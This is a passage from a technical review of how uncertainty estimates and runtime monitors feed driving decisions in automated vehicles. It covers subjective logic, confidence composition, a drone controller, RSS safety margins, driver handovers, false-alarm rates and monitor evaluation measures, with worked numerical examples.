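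Engineers often choose the reliability by judgement. In an exercise about a possible car bomb, *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010) uses approximate values of 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 for four sources. A system can instead compute a doubt estimate for every input, but to serve as a discount, the estimate must measure the chance that the source provides no information, which is not the same as its error rate. A well-calibrated classifier that outputs 90% is wrong 10% of the time and needs no discount. If the classifier is no better than a coin toss in 40% of cases and wrong 10% of the time in the rest, the discount should be 0.40, but the error rate is only 0.26.

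A classifier can also be reliable for one category and unreliable for another. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* uses a separate reliability, β, for each true category and replaces that category's plausibility, pl, with 1 − β + β × pl. Plausibility is the upper end of the range, so before discounting it is 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for a motorcycle. Suppose the training set contained thousands of cars but few motorcycles, and the reliability is 0.95 for cars and 0.2 for motorcycles. Discounting raises the plausibility of a car only slightly, to 0.905, but raises that of a motorcycle to 0.82. The classifier's evidence against a motorcycle has little effect because the classifier would probably not have recognised one.

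An ordinary classifier assigns probabilities only to single categories, so any mass on "either" has to come from discounting. Random-set networks learn to assign values to sets of categories directly.

### Subjective logic in a network of components

Subjective logic extends discounting to systems in which components depend on one another. It uses opinions on yes-or-no statements, such as "this vehicle is a car". An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, the probability of the statement before any evidence. The formula in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) multiplies a source's belief and disbelief by the trust in that source and moves the rest to uncertainty. With a trust of 0.6, the classifier's belief of 0.9 and disbelief of 0.1 again become 0.54 and 0.06, with 0.40 left as uncertainty.

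To convert an opinion into a probability, multiply the uncertainty by the base rate and add the belief. A base rate of 0.5 gives 0.74, as before. If 95% of the vehicles on the road are cars, the base rate is 0.95 and the probability is 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.92. A base rate taken from local traffic is usually more sensible than a uniform one.

*Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the software of an automated test vehicle. It represents the software as a graph in which each component points to the components that use its data. The graph also includes runtime monitors, which check other components while the vehicle drives. Each monitor supplies an opinion on whether the component it checks is working.

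To assess a component, the framework discounts each monitor's opinion by the trust in that monitor and fuses the results. It separately deduces an opinion from the state of the component's inputs, using engineers' assumptions about what happens when an input fails. For example, the planner may need both a correct map and a correct position. If the map is correct with probability 0.9, the position is correct with probability 0.8, and their failures are independent, both are correct with probability 0.72. The framework then fuses the deduced opinion with the monitors' opinion and moves on to the next component, ending at an artificial node that represents the whole system.

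The planner's monitor uses learned distributions, much like the density estimates for doubt. It measures how far each point of a planned path lies from the centre of the lane and checks whether that distance fits the distribution learned for that point. Nearer points get more weight. For a path with four points, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If only the furthest point is abnormal, the normal points have 90% of the total weight. If the uncertainty is 0.2 because it is not entirely clear which lanes the path follows, the belief that the planner works is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With the same uncertainty, the belief falls to 0.48 if only the nearest point is abnormal.

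The framework uses cumulative fusion, which treats opinions as separate pieces of evidence. For two opinions with beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) and u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

Two identical opinions with a belief of 0.54 and an uncertainty of 0.40 combine to a belief of 0.675 and an uncertainty of 0.25. Combining ten reduces the uncertainty to about 0.06. This reduction is reasonable if the opinions come from ten independent monitors, but not if all ten rely on the same faulty position, because their agreement then adds no information.

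The test vehicle has this problem on a small scale. One monitor checks the lane map for internal faults, such as implausible changes in lane width, and another compares the map with sensor data. Both need the vehicle's position to find the right part of the map, but Orf and colleagues fuse their opinions cumulatively. Their graph records that monitors depend on other components, so a detected positioning fault can reduce trust in both monitors, but an undetected one can still mislead both and make the result look well supported. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for tracking trust inside neural networks, chooses the type of fusion based on whether the sources are correlated. Averaging fusion, for example, leaves the uncertainty of two identical opinions at 0.40.

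Fusion can also hide a fault earlier in the chain. Suppose the inputs look bad, so the deduced opinion on the planner has a belief of 0.10, a disbelief of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.20. If the planner's own monitor reports a belief of 0.90, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.05, the fused belief is 0.77. The monitor's opinion counts for more because its uncertainty is lower, even though a path can look normal on a wrong map.

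Orf and colleagues tested the framework on recordings from their vehicle. When they lowered the trust in the planner's monitor, the discounted belief fell, and when they raised the trust, the belief closely followed the monitor's opinion. The planner's monitor also had the greatest influence on the overall opinion. These results show that the operators behave as intended, but Orf and colleagues do not report how often the overall opinion correctly identified a fault.

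### Confidence composition

The independence rule gave a false alarm for fourteen harmless vehicles because it required every prediction to be right. Ruchkin and colleagues instead start by proving that a controller is safe if certain assumptions hold, such as a limit on sensor noise. A monitor then estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a composition rule combines these probabilities according to the logic of the proof.

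Staying in lane might be safe if the predictions for two neighbouring vehicles are right, whatever the other twelve vehicles do. With a doubt of 0.1 about each of the two, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the combined doubt is only 0.19. If either of two sensors is enough, the rule uses the chance that at least one works.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested several rules on two simulated systems, each with a proof that rests on two assumptions. In one, an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 110 steps. The proof assumes that the starting position and sensor noise lie within certain limits, and that the hill is the less steep of two possible ones. In the other, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The proof assumes that the vehicle has a suitable position and heading, and that it moves as the model predicts.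 In a third of the runs a fin jams, which violates the second assumption.

For each system, a state monitor checks the assumption about position and a model monitor checks whether the observed motion fits the model. The table shows how well their confidences predicted safety in 2,002 runs of the car and 194 runs of the underwater vehicle. AUROC here measures how well the confidences separate safe cases from unsafe ones, and the gap is the average difference between confidence and observed safety.

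| Rule | Car: AUROC | Car: gap | Underwater: AUROC | Underwater: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian update | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination separates safe from unsafe cases better than either monitor alone. The product also beats the weighted average on every measure in the table, as expected when safety requires both assumptions to hold, because the product is low whenever either confidence is low. For example, confidences of 0.95 and 0.10 give a product of 0.095 but an equal-weight average of 0.525.

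Ruchkin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the product's average gap, measured against whether both assumptions hold. If each monitor's confidence is off by at most 0.05 and has a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.11. The corresponding limit for the weighted average is always at least 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

Logistic regression and the Bayesian update learn from recordings in which both monitors run together, so they can pick up relations between the monitors. The Bayesian update is best at ranking the underwater cases but has the largest gap for the car, probably because it multiplies in new evidence at every step as if successive steps were independent.

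Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make the product more cautious by squaring it, which turns 0.81 into 0.66. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence they had measured but raised the average gap from 0.11 to 0.24. For the car, it hardly reduced the overconfidence, because that occurred at confidences above 0.9, which squaring lowers only a little.

Violating an assumption does not always lead to failure. The car still reached the top in time in 18% of the runs that violated the assumptions, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6% of such runs. These figures are low, so the assumptions were good indicators of safety here. A proof with needlessly strict assumptions would cause many more false alarms.

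The bounds also require that violations of the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues call this requirement conservative unless the violations share a cause. But when confidences are multiplied, a shared cause makes the product too cautious. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time, the product is 0.81, but if one shared cause accounts for all violations, both hold 90% of the time. A shared cause does make the combined confidence too high when either of two sensors is enough. If each sensor works 90% of the time, assuming independence gives a confidence of 0.99, but a fully shared cause gives only 0.90.

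### The Constitutional Controller

*The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that uses doubt to steer a small drone around obstacles and forbidden zones. The "constitution" is a set of traffic rules and facts, and the facts can have probabilities. In the test area, the drone must not fly over red blocks, must keep its distance from yellow ones and must slow to below 0.8 m/s over green ones.

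The controller calculates the probability that a location complies with the rules by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that satisfy them. In one of Kohaut and colleagues' examples, the map is imprecise, so a location has a 20% chance of lying over a red block, which would break one rule. The location is about a metre from the nearest yellow block and the drone is flying at about 0.3 m/s, so it almost certainly meets the other two rules. The probability of compliance is therefore 80%.

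This calculation assumes that the drone will be exactly where it intends to be. In reality it drifts off course, and by how much depends on its speed, its heading and the settings of its motor control. Kohaut and colleagues recorded the drone's position errors on test flights and fitted a normalizing flow to them. The result is a density of position errors for any given combination of speed, heading and settings, and this density is what they call doubt. To assess a planned position, the controller averages compliance over the places where the drone might actually end up:

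P(compliance at x) = ∫ P(compliance at y) × δ(y | conditions) dy,

where δ is the density of the drone's actual position y when it aims for x.

Suppose the drone plans to fly half a metre from the straight edge of a forbidden zone, and its sideways error follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m, the edge is 2.5 standard deviations away and the probability of compliance is 99.4%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the edge is only one standard deviation away and the probability is 84.1%.

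The path planner adds up a penalty for every position on a route, equal to the travel time minus twice the natural logarithm of the probability of compliance. When that probability is 99.4%, the logarithmic term adds 0.012 to the penalty. At 84.1% it adds 0.35, about 29 times as much. A drone that becomes less accurate at high speed can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing down or by choosing a route with more room.

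In the experiments, a palm-sized quadcopter flew back and forth between two landing pads. It could take a short route between yellow blocks, a longer one over green blocks or a still longer one without restrictions. Kohaut and colleagues compared their Constitutional Controller with an earlier planner that uses the same rules and map but does not allow for position errors. Each made 15 flights at each of three fixed speeds, up to 1 m/s. The earlier planner always chose the short route and crashed in 11 of its 45 flights, all at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller changed its route with the speed and had no crashes.

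The difference at high speed is too large to be chance, but 15 flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. At 0.5 m/s, the earlier planner took the riskier route and completed every flight, so extra caution brought no visible benefit at that speed. When Kohaut and colleagues also let their controller choose the speed, the drone started fast, slowed down before the green blocks and sped up again after them.

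Assuming a position error of zero would reproduce the earlier planner. They claim that setting the weight of compliance to zero would do this, but by their own cost formula, that would remove the traffic rules altogether.

In the TNO system, doubt reflects how unfamiliar a network's inputs are. Kohaut and colleagues instead base doubt on a density that describes the drone's own errors, and caution increases as the density spreads out. A fast flight can closely resemble the test flights and still need a wide margin, because the drone is known to be inaccurate at that speed.

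Their doubt also cannot show that conditions are new. Wind is not among the flow's inputs, so it would return the same density of position errors in a strong crosswind as in still air. At a speed well above those of the test flights, it would return a density without any indication that it was extrapolating. A likelihood check on speed could detect the excessive speed, but detecting the crosswind would require measuring the wind or comparing the current position errors with the learned density.

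## From a doubt value to a driving decision

The Constitutional Controller responds to doubt by changing the drone's route and speed. A car in traffic can also widen its safety margins, ignore the doubtful output, ask the driver to take over or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A minimal-risk manoeuvre is an automatic action, such as a controlled stop, that brings the vehicle to a safer state. These responses differ in what information the doubt value must provide and in the harm they cause when the doubt is unfounded.

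| Response, from mild to severe | What it needs from the doubt value | Cost if the doubt is unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Higher doubt must mean a higher risk of error | Lost time |
| Widen safety margins | A range of possible errors in metres or metres per second | Lost time, and gaps that other cars fill |
| Use another sensor | The component or measurement in doubt | Loss of correct information |
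| Ask the driver to take over | A warning several seconds ahead | A driver who learns to ignore requests |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Lasting doubt, and knowledge of what still works | A vehicle standing in traffic |

### The expected-cost rule

A system can choose the response with the lowest expected loss. If braking carries a loss of 1 unit from delay and discomfort, failing to brake for a hazard carries a loss of 50 units, and braking always prevents the harm, the vehicle should brake when the probability of a hazard is above 1/50, or 0.02.

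The network's own hazard probability, p, is only meaningful where the network is reliable. If the doubt d is the probability that it is unreliable in the current situation, the overall probability is a mixture:

P(hazard) = (1 − d) × p + d × q,

where q is the hazard rate when the network is unreliable. With p = 0.01, d = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the result is 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028. Going by the network alone, the vehicle would keep its speed. With the doubt included, it brakes.

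Most of the 0.028 comes from q, and 0.1 was an assumption. The table shows what happens with other values.

| Assumed q | P(hazard) at a doubt of 0.2 | Brakes? | Doubt above which it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.012 | No | Never |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | Yes | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.108 | Yes | 0.02 |

The decision changes at q = 0.06. Engineers can estimate q from unfamiliar situations in held-out recordings, but these recordings contain few such situations, and the next one on the road may not resemble any of them.

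Adding a milder response makes the choice of q less critical. Suppose slowing down adds a loss of 0.2 and reduces the loss from a hazard from 50 to 30. Slowing down then has the lowest expected loss for hazard probabilities between 0.01 and about 0.027, and braking has the lowest above that. If an engineer assumes a q of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the car now slows down, whereas without this option it would do nothing.

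The rule also requires the doubt to be a probability. In the earlier example of a vehicle accelerating at 1 m/s², ranking gave a doubt of 0.75 and the logistic curve gave 0.07. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the hazard probability is 0.078 using the rank and 0.016 using the curve, so the car would brake for an ordinary vehicle only because its designers chose the rank as the scale. Even the fitted value from the curve is approximate, because the mixture, like discounting, requires the probability that the output is worthless rather than the error rate.

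Doubt can also make the vehicle less cautious. If the network outputs a hazard probability of 0.03, the doubt is 0.9 and q is 0.01, then the mixture is 0.012 and the car no longer brakes. That decision is right if 0.01 is the correct value of q. Designers who don't trust their estimate of q can let doubt raise the hazard probability but never lower it.

### Slowing down with a random-set network

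In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) use a network's uncertainty to adjust the speed of a real car. The car races in a student competition on tracks marked with coloured cones. It locates the cones with a camera and lidar, plans a path and sets a target speed. A separate network uses the camera image to classify the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, where hard means more than 60 degrees. If the classifier is uncertain, the controller reduces the target speed.

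The classifier is a random-set network, so it can assign belief not only to each of the seven layouts but also to a set, such as "medium or hard left". With a belief of 0.6 in "medium left" and 0.4 in that set, splitting the 0.4 evenly gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The uncertainty measure is the entropy of such probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 when one layout is certain and 2.81 when all seven are equally likely. The example gives 0.72. An ordinary classifier that output 0.8 and 0.2 would have the same entropy, so the speed rule makes little direct use of the sets.

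The random-set network was trained on 735 images, including 147 for validation. It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network (a difference of 14 images) and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. The images came from recordings sampled five times a second, so if neighbouring frames were in both the training and test sets, all three figures are too high. On another 268 images, which showed random cones, fallen cones or confusing junctions, the random-set network's output tended to have higher entropy than on images of normal track.

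The controller applies five speed levels. The middle column converts each entropy into the number of equally likely layouts that would produce it.

| Entropy | Equally likely layouts | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | Fewer than 4.6 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 4.6 to 4.9 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 4.9 to 5.3 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 5.3 to 6.1 | 60% |
| 2.6 and above | More than 6.1 | 0% |

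These limits are lenient, since the car keeps its full requested speed even when the classifier is as uncertain as if it were guessing among four layouts. A rise in entropy from 2.4 to 2.6 then cuts the speed from 80% of the requested value to zero.

The entropy doesn't reflect how dangerous a mistake would be, either. When the network classified a hard right turn as a medium right, the average entropy was 2.45, which would cut the car's speed to 60%. When it classified a hard right as an easy left, the average was 2.31, which would cut the speed only to 80%, even though the turn direction was wrong. With so few test images, these averages may come from only a few mistakes.

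Manchingal and colleagues report two drives, with speeds given in wheel revolutions. On a normal track, the car followed the requested speed closely for about 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in the more complex turns and nearly stopped a few times in the last 30 seconds. These near-stops were probably false alarms. On a track with random and fallen cones, the car was much slower throughout and often close to a standstill. The drives show that the mechanism works in a moving car, but they don't establish whether it prevents accidents, because there are no crash counts or comparison runs at full speed.

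### Wider margins and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules

To widen a margin, a system needs to know how far off a measurement could be. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides the margins. It comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

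d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and v_f the speed of the vehicle ahead. During its response time ρ, the ego vehicle may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than b_f.

If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the ego vehicle covers 15 metres before braking and 96 metres while braking. The vehicle ahead stops in 56 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 55 metres.

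The guarantee holds only if the measured speeds are right. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing each measured value with a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. An object of uncertain type gets a broader category, such as "lane obstruction" instead of "vehicle". The car may then take only actions that the rules permit for every combination of values in the ranges. The chosen probability is a lower bound on the probability that a permitted action is safe (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, 2021).

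In an example from Salay and colleagues, the measured speed of 30 m/s has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the range is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. For the following distance, the lowest speed in the range matters, because a slower vehicle can stop sooner. With the parameters above, the distances are:

| Confidence | Lowest speed of vehicle ahead | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
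| Single measured value | 30 m/s | 55 m |
| 68% | 29 m/s | 59 m |
| 95% | 28 m/s | 62 m |
| 99.99% | 26.1 m/s | 69 m |

The method in the last row assumes that errors follow a bell curve even far into its tails, which engineers can rarely check. Salay and colleagues state that the method depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates.

Widening these ranges is not enough when the network's output may be worthless. If there is a 20% chance of that, a range with 95% confidence is only guaranteed to contain the true speed 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. Widening the range raises this to 80% at most. To reach 95%, the system has to allow for speeds that the network's output rules out. If it allows for a stationary vehicle ahead, the minimum distance rises to 111 metres. Wider margins are a good response to ordinary measurement error, but once the doubt exceeds the error rate that the designers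 accept, the system needs information from another source.

How much certainty the car needs depends on the question. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki proposes an error probability of one in a billion for whether something blocks the lane, but one in 10,000 for whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle. If the obstruction is certain enough but its type is not, the car treats it as something it may have to stop for. Czarnecki also saw limits to the approach in 2019. Learned components could not reach the certainty that collision avoidance requires, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection was far from useful in practice, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) already made cars drive more cautiously than people do, for example when merging.

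The main objection to wider margins is that they make the car drive too cautiously, a problem Salay and colleagues leave to future work. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) gives the example of a following distance that is safe on an icy hill but so long that few people would want a car that kept it on dry, flat roads. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow classes and proving a distance safe for each, which works only if the car recognises the class it is in. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (2022), Bernhard, Hart and colleagues instead let the designer set the acceptable probability that the true safety margin is larger than the one the car keeps. In simulated motorway merging, this setting let them trade safety against progress.

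A planner can also treat margins as a matter of degree. The later TNO planner by van der Ploeg and colleagues puts a risk field around each object. Its reasoner rates each object as low, medium or high risk, and a higher rating changes the field's height and width. The planner then weighs the risk of passing close to the object against comfort and progress. Doubt about an object could also raise its risk level, without forcing a particular manoeuvre.

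### Using another sensor

Before a system can set an output aside, it has to identify which component is in doubt. A single competence value for the scene can't show whether the doubt is about the camera or the map.

The replacement also has to be better in the current conditions. Radar can take over from a camera in fog, but two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen will fail together. The car should treat a doubtful "obstacle ahead" differently from a doubtful "road clear", because ignoring the first can cause a collision, while ignoring the second usually only delays the car.

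Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, avoid the choice by using both sensors all the time. Their guard checks the commands of a trained driving network against five rules, including an RSS-style stopping distance. One channel of the guard relies on objects that the camera has classified, and the other uses radar to find anything solid on the planned path. The guard applies the stricter of the two limits. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar channel made the guard intervene.

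The guard takes uncertainty into account at traffic lights. If the evidence for a red light is weak, it partially restricts the speed instead of requiring an abrupt stop.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair contained the same hazard, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3% on the unfamiliar routes and fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on the familiar ones. Collisions with pedestrians dropped from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, but violations for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. The results without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so small differences may partly reflect the separate runs.

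The guard can only restrict the network's output. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, no safe command remained, so the guard stopped the car.

### Asking the driver to take over

A handover needs enough warning for the driver to respond. TNO's system forecasts competence two seconds ahead, but drivers often need longer to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. In the earlier example, competence is 0.75 at the moment of the request and falls by 0.1 per second. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the network keeps driving until competence has fallen to 0.48, well below the threshold of 0.6.

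Takeover times vary widely around the average. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers in a simulator who were under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Studies also usually stop measuring takeover time when the driver first acts, but understanding the traffic can take longer.

UN Regulation No. 157 allows far more time. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, and since 2023 it has allowed them to drive at up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe fault. Until then it must keep driving, though it may slow down. If a problem is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must make the request early enough to stop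 the car before that point. If the problem is unexpected, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

A sudden rise in doubt is an unexpected problem, so a two-second forecast does not in itself conflict with the regulation. But the car has to remain safe for the whole transition. At 100 km/h it travels 56 metres in two seconds and 278 metres in ten. If the driver never responds, braking at 4 m/s² adds 7 seconds and 96 metres, so the forecast covers two of the 17 seconds.

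Extending TNO's straight-line forecast to 10 seconds would not solve this, because ordinary fluctuations in competence could then easily trigger a handover. With a competence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.6, the two-second forecast triggers a handover if competence is falling by more than 0.175 per second, while a ten-second forecast would do so at 0.035 per second. A better solution is a backup that can drive safely for the full transition without the network in doubt, for instance by slowing down and following the lane with other sensors.

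A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN official quoted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The regulations do not cover assistance systems such as the one in the Bathmen crash.

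One of the new texts is UN Regulation No. 185. According to a March 2026 meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation*, the drafts rely less than conventional vehicle rules on strict pass/fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer that uses doubt to trigger handovers would therefore need evidence that its warnings come early enough for the people who drive its vehicles.

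### Stopping without the driver

A vehicle without an available driver has to bring itself to a safer state. A UN draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) replaces the term for this in one table, "minimal risk manoeuvre", with the broader "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

Stopping on a motorway creates a new hazard, as the fatal crash into a stationary low-loader near Den Bommel showed. The expected-cost rule can account for this by giving a stop in a live lane a higher cost than braking. If the stop costs 10 units instead of the 1 unit for braking, it is worthwhile only when the hazard probability is above 0.2. With q at 0.1, even a doubt of 1 gives a hazard probability of just 0.1, so a brief spell of doubt would never justify such a stop. Doubt that lasts for minutes could justify one, because the car faces the risk again with every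 further decision.

The system also has to identify which components are still reliable. Moving to the hard shoulder requires a view of the lane beside the car, so if doubt about the side cameras is high, stopping in the current lane may be safer. A high doubt value that doesn't indicate its source is not enough to choose between these two options.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that relying on the network would be dangerous in 1 frame out of 10,000, and that a runtime monitor flags 95% of these frames and 5% of the rest. Out of a million frames, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%.

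At ten frames per second, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Slowing slightly that often might be tolerable, but no driver would accept so many requests to take over. Under the expected-cost rule, a flag alone does not even justify braking, because the hazard probability of 0.002 is far below the threshold of 0.02.

The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Even if the monitor detected every hazard, that share would still be 0.2%. To reach a hazard probability of 0.02 per alarm, the monitor could flag at most about 0.5% of harmless frames. For half of all alarms to be real, it could flag at most about one harmless frame in 10,500.

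The share of alarms that are real also depends on driving conditions. If 1 frame in 100 is hazardous, as might happen in thick fog, 16% of the same monitor's alarms are real. A system could therefore respond more strongly to the same doubt value in fog than on a clear day.

### Persistence rules and separate thresholds

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring doubt to persist. If the monitor must flag three frames in a row before raising an alarm, and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.0125%. The monitor still catches 86% of hazards that last three frames, and about 41% of its alarms are now real. However, each alarm comes two frames later, which is 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

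Requiring a flag in at least three of five frames misses fewer hazards. If errors are independent between frames, this rule detects 99.9% of hazards that last for all five frames and has a false-alarm rate of 0.12%. About 8% of its alarms are real.

But errors in successive frames are rarely independent. If a false flag has an 80% chance of carrying over to the next frame, 3.2% of harmless three-frame sequences still cause an alarm. At most 0.3% of alarms are then real, even if the monitor never misses a hazard. Persistence rules remove brief glitches such as tracking errors, but they do little about errors caused by vehicles or weather missing from the training data.

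Separate thresholds for starting and ending a response prevent rapid switching. With a single threshold of 0.5, a doubt value that moves from 0.48 to 0.52, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.47 changes the car's behaviour four times. If the response starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.4, these values change nothing. The racing car of Manchingal and colleagues sets its speed from the entropy at each moment, so a small fluctuation around 2.6 can switch it between 60% of the requested speed and zero.

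The gap between the thresholds delays both the start and the end of the response. If doubt rises by 0.1 per second, a threshold of 0.6 triggers the response one second later than a threshold of 0.5, and a car at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres in that second. If doubt later falls at the same rate, the response lasts one second longer.

The delays add up when a system combines these methods. If the smoothing formula from earlier gives each new frame a weight of 0.2, the smoothed value takes five frames to pass 0.6 after doubt jumps from 0 to 1. Waiting for two more frames brings the total delay to seven frames, or 0.7 seconds, which is more than a third of TNO's two-second warning.

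The system can wait longer before some responses than others. It can ease off the accelerator at the first doubtful frame, since this causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, and request a handover only if the doubt persists. Slowing down early also makes the wait less risky, because a car that has slowed from 100 to 80 km/h needs 36% less distance to brake to a stop.

A system should also act on evidence of danger for longer than on evidence of safety. If a confirmed obstacle briefly disappears from the sensor data, the guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues still accounts for it for a short time. A system could treat doubt the same way, responding within a few frames when doubt rises but waiting several seconds after it falls before returning to full speed.

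## Whether doubt predicts failure, and what a safety case can claim from it

Reacting to doubt helps only if doubt is high when the network makes mistakes. Many studies instead test whether a monitor recognises data unlike the training data. Unfamiliar data and errors only partly overlap, so a monitor can be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other.

### Unfamiliar data and wrong answers

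| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | A car with an ordinary speed and distance cuts in, as predicted | In a left turn through dense traffic, a type of scene in the training data, the planned path ends in a collision |
| Unfamiliar data | A detector trained on summer images recognises a pedestrian in a winter coat | At a drop-off area, a type of scene missing from the training data, the planned path leaves the drivable area |

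The two planning errors come from simulations in *REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. The winter coat example is adapted from Ferreira and colleagues.

A doubt estimate based only on likelihood will miss errors on inputs that look ordinary. Hodge and colleagues describe two reasons a network may misread a traffic sign. The sign may appear in too few training images, in which case a density estimate might flag it as unusual. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is quite common, because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Ferreira and colleagues add deliberate attacks, such as painting black lines on the road to make a network detect a lane, and warn that these are likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

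Suppose a network processes 10,000 frames, of which 500 are unfamiliar. It is wrong on 30% of the unfamiliar frames (150 errors) and 3% of the familiar ones (285 errors). A monitor that flags every unfamiliar frame and no others raises 500 alarms. It catches 150 of the 435 errors, or 34%, and the other 350 alarms are for frames the network got right.

More training data can make this share smaller. If unfamiliar frames drop from 5% to 1% and the error rates stay the same, only 30 of the remaining 327 errors are on unfamiliar frames. The same perfect monitor now catches 9% of errors, although the network has improved overall. Engineers could make the monitor more sensitive so that it also flags some familiar frames, but this helps only if errors are more common among the least likely of those frames.

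### What the usual measures leave out

The AUROC is the probability that a frame that should trigger an alarm scores higher than one that shouldn't. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every alarm threshold.

A monitor's AUROC depends on which frames it is meant to flag. The monitor in the example has an AUROC of 1 for recognising unfamiliar frames but only 0.65 for recognising errors.

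The other common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Engineers set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the frames that should trigger an alarm, then measure the share of the other frames it flags. Studies of unfamiliar data often do the reverse, as Keser and colleagues did, and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar frames pass.

Two hypothetical monitors show how misleading both measures can be. Monitor A scores 60% of errors higher than any correct answer but can't distinguish the remaining errors from correct answers. Monitor B scores 60% of correct answers lower than any error but can't distinguish the remaining correct answers from errors.

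| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |
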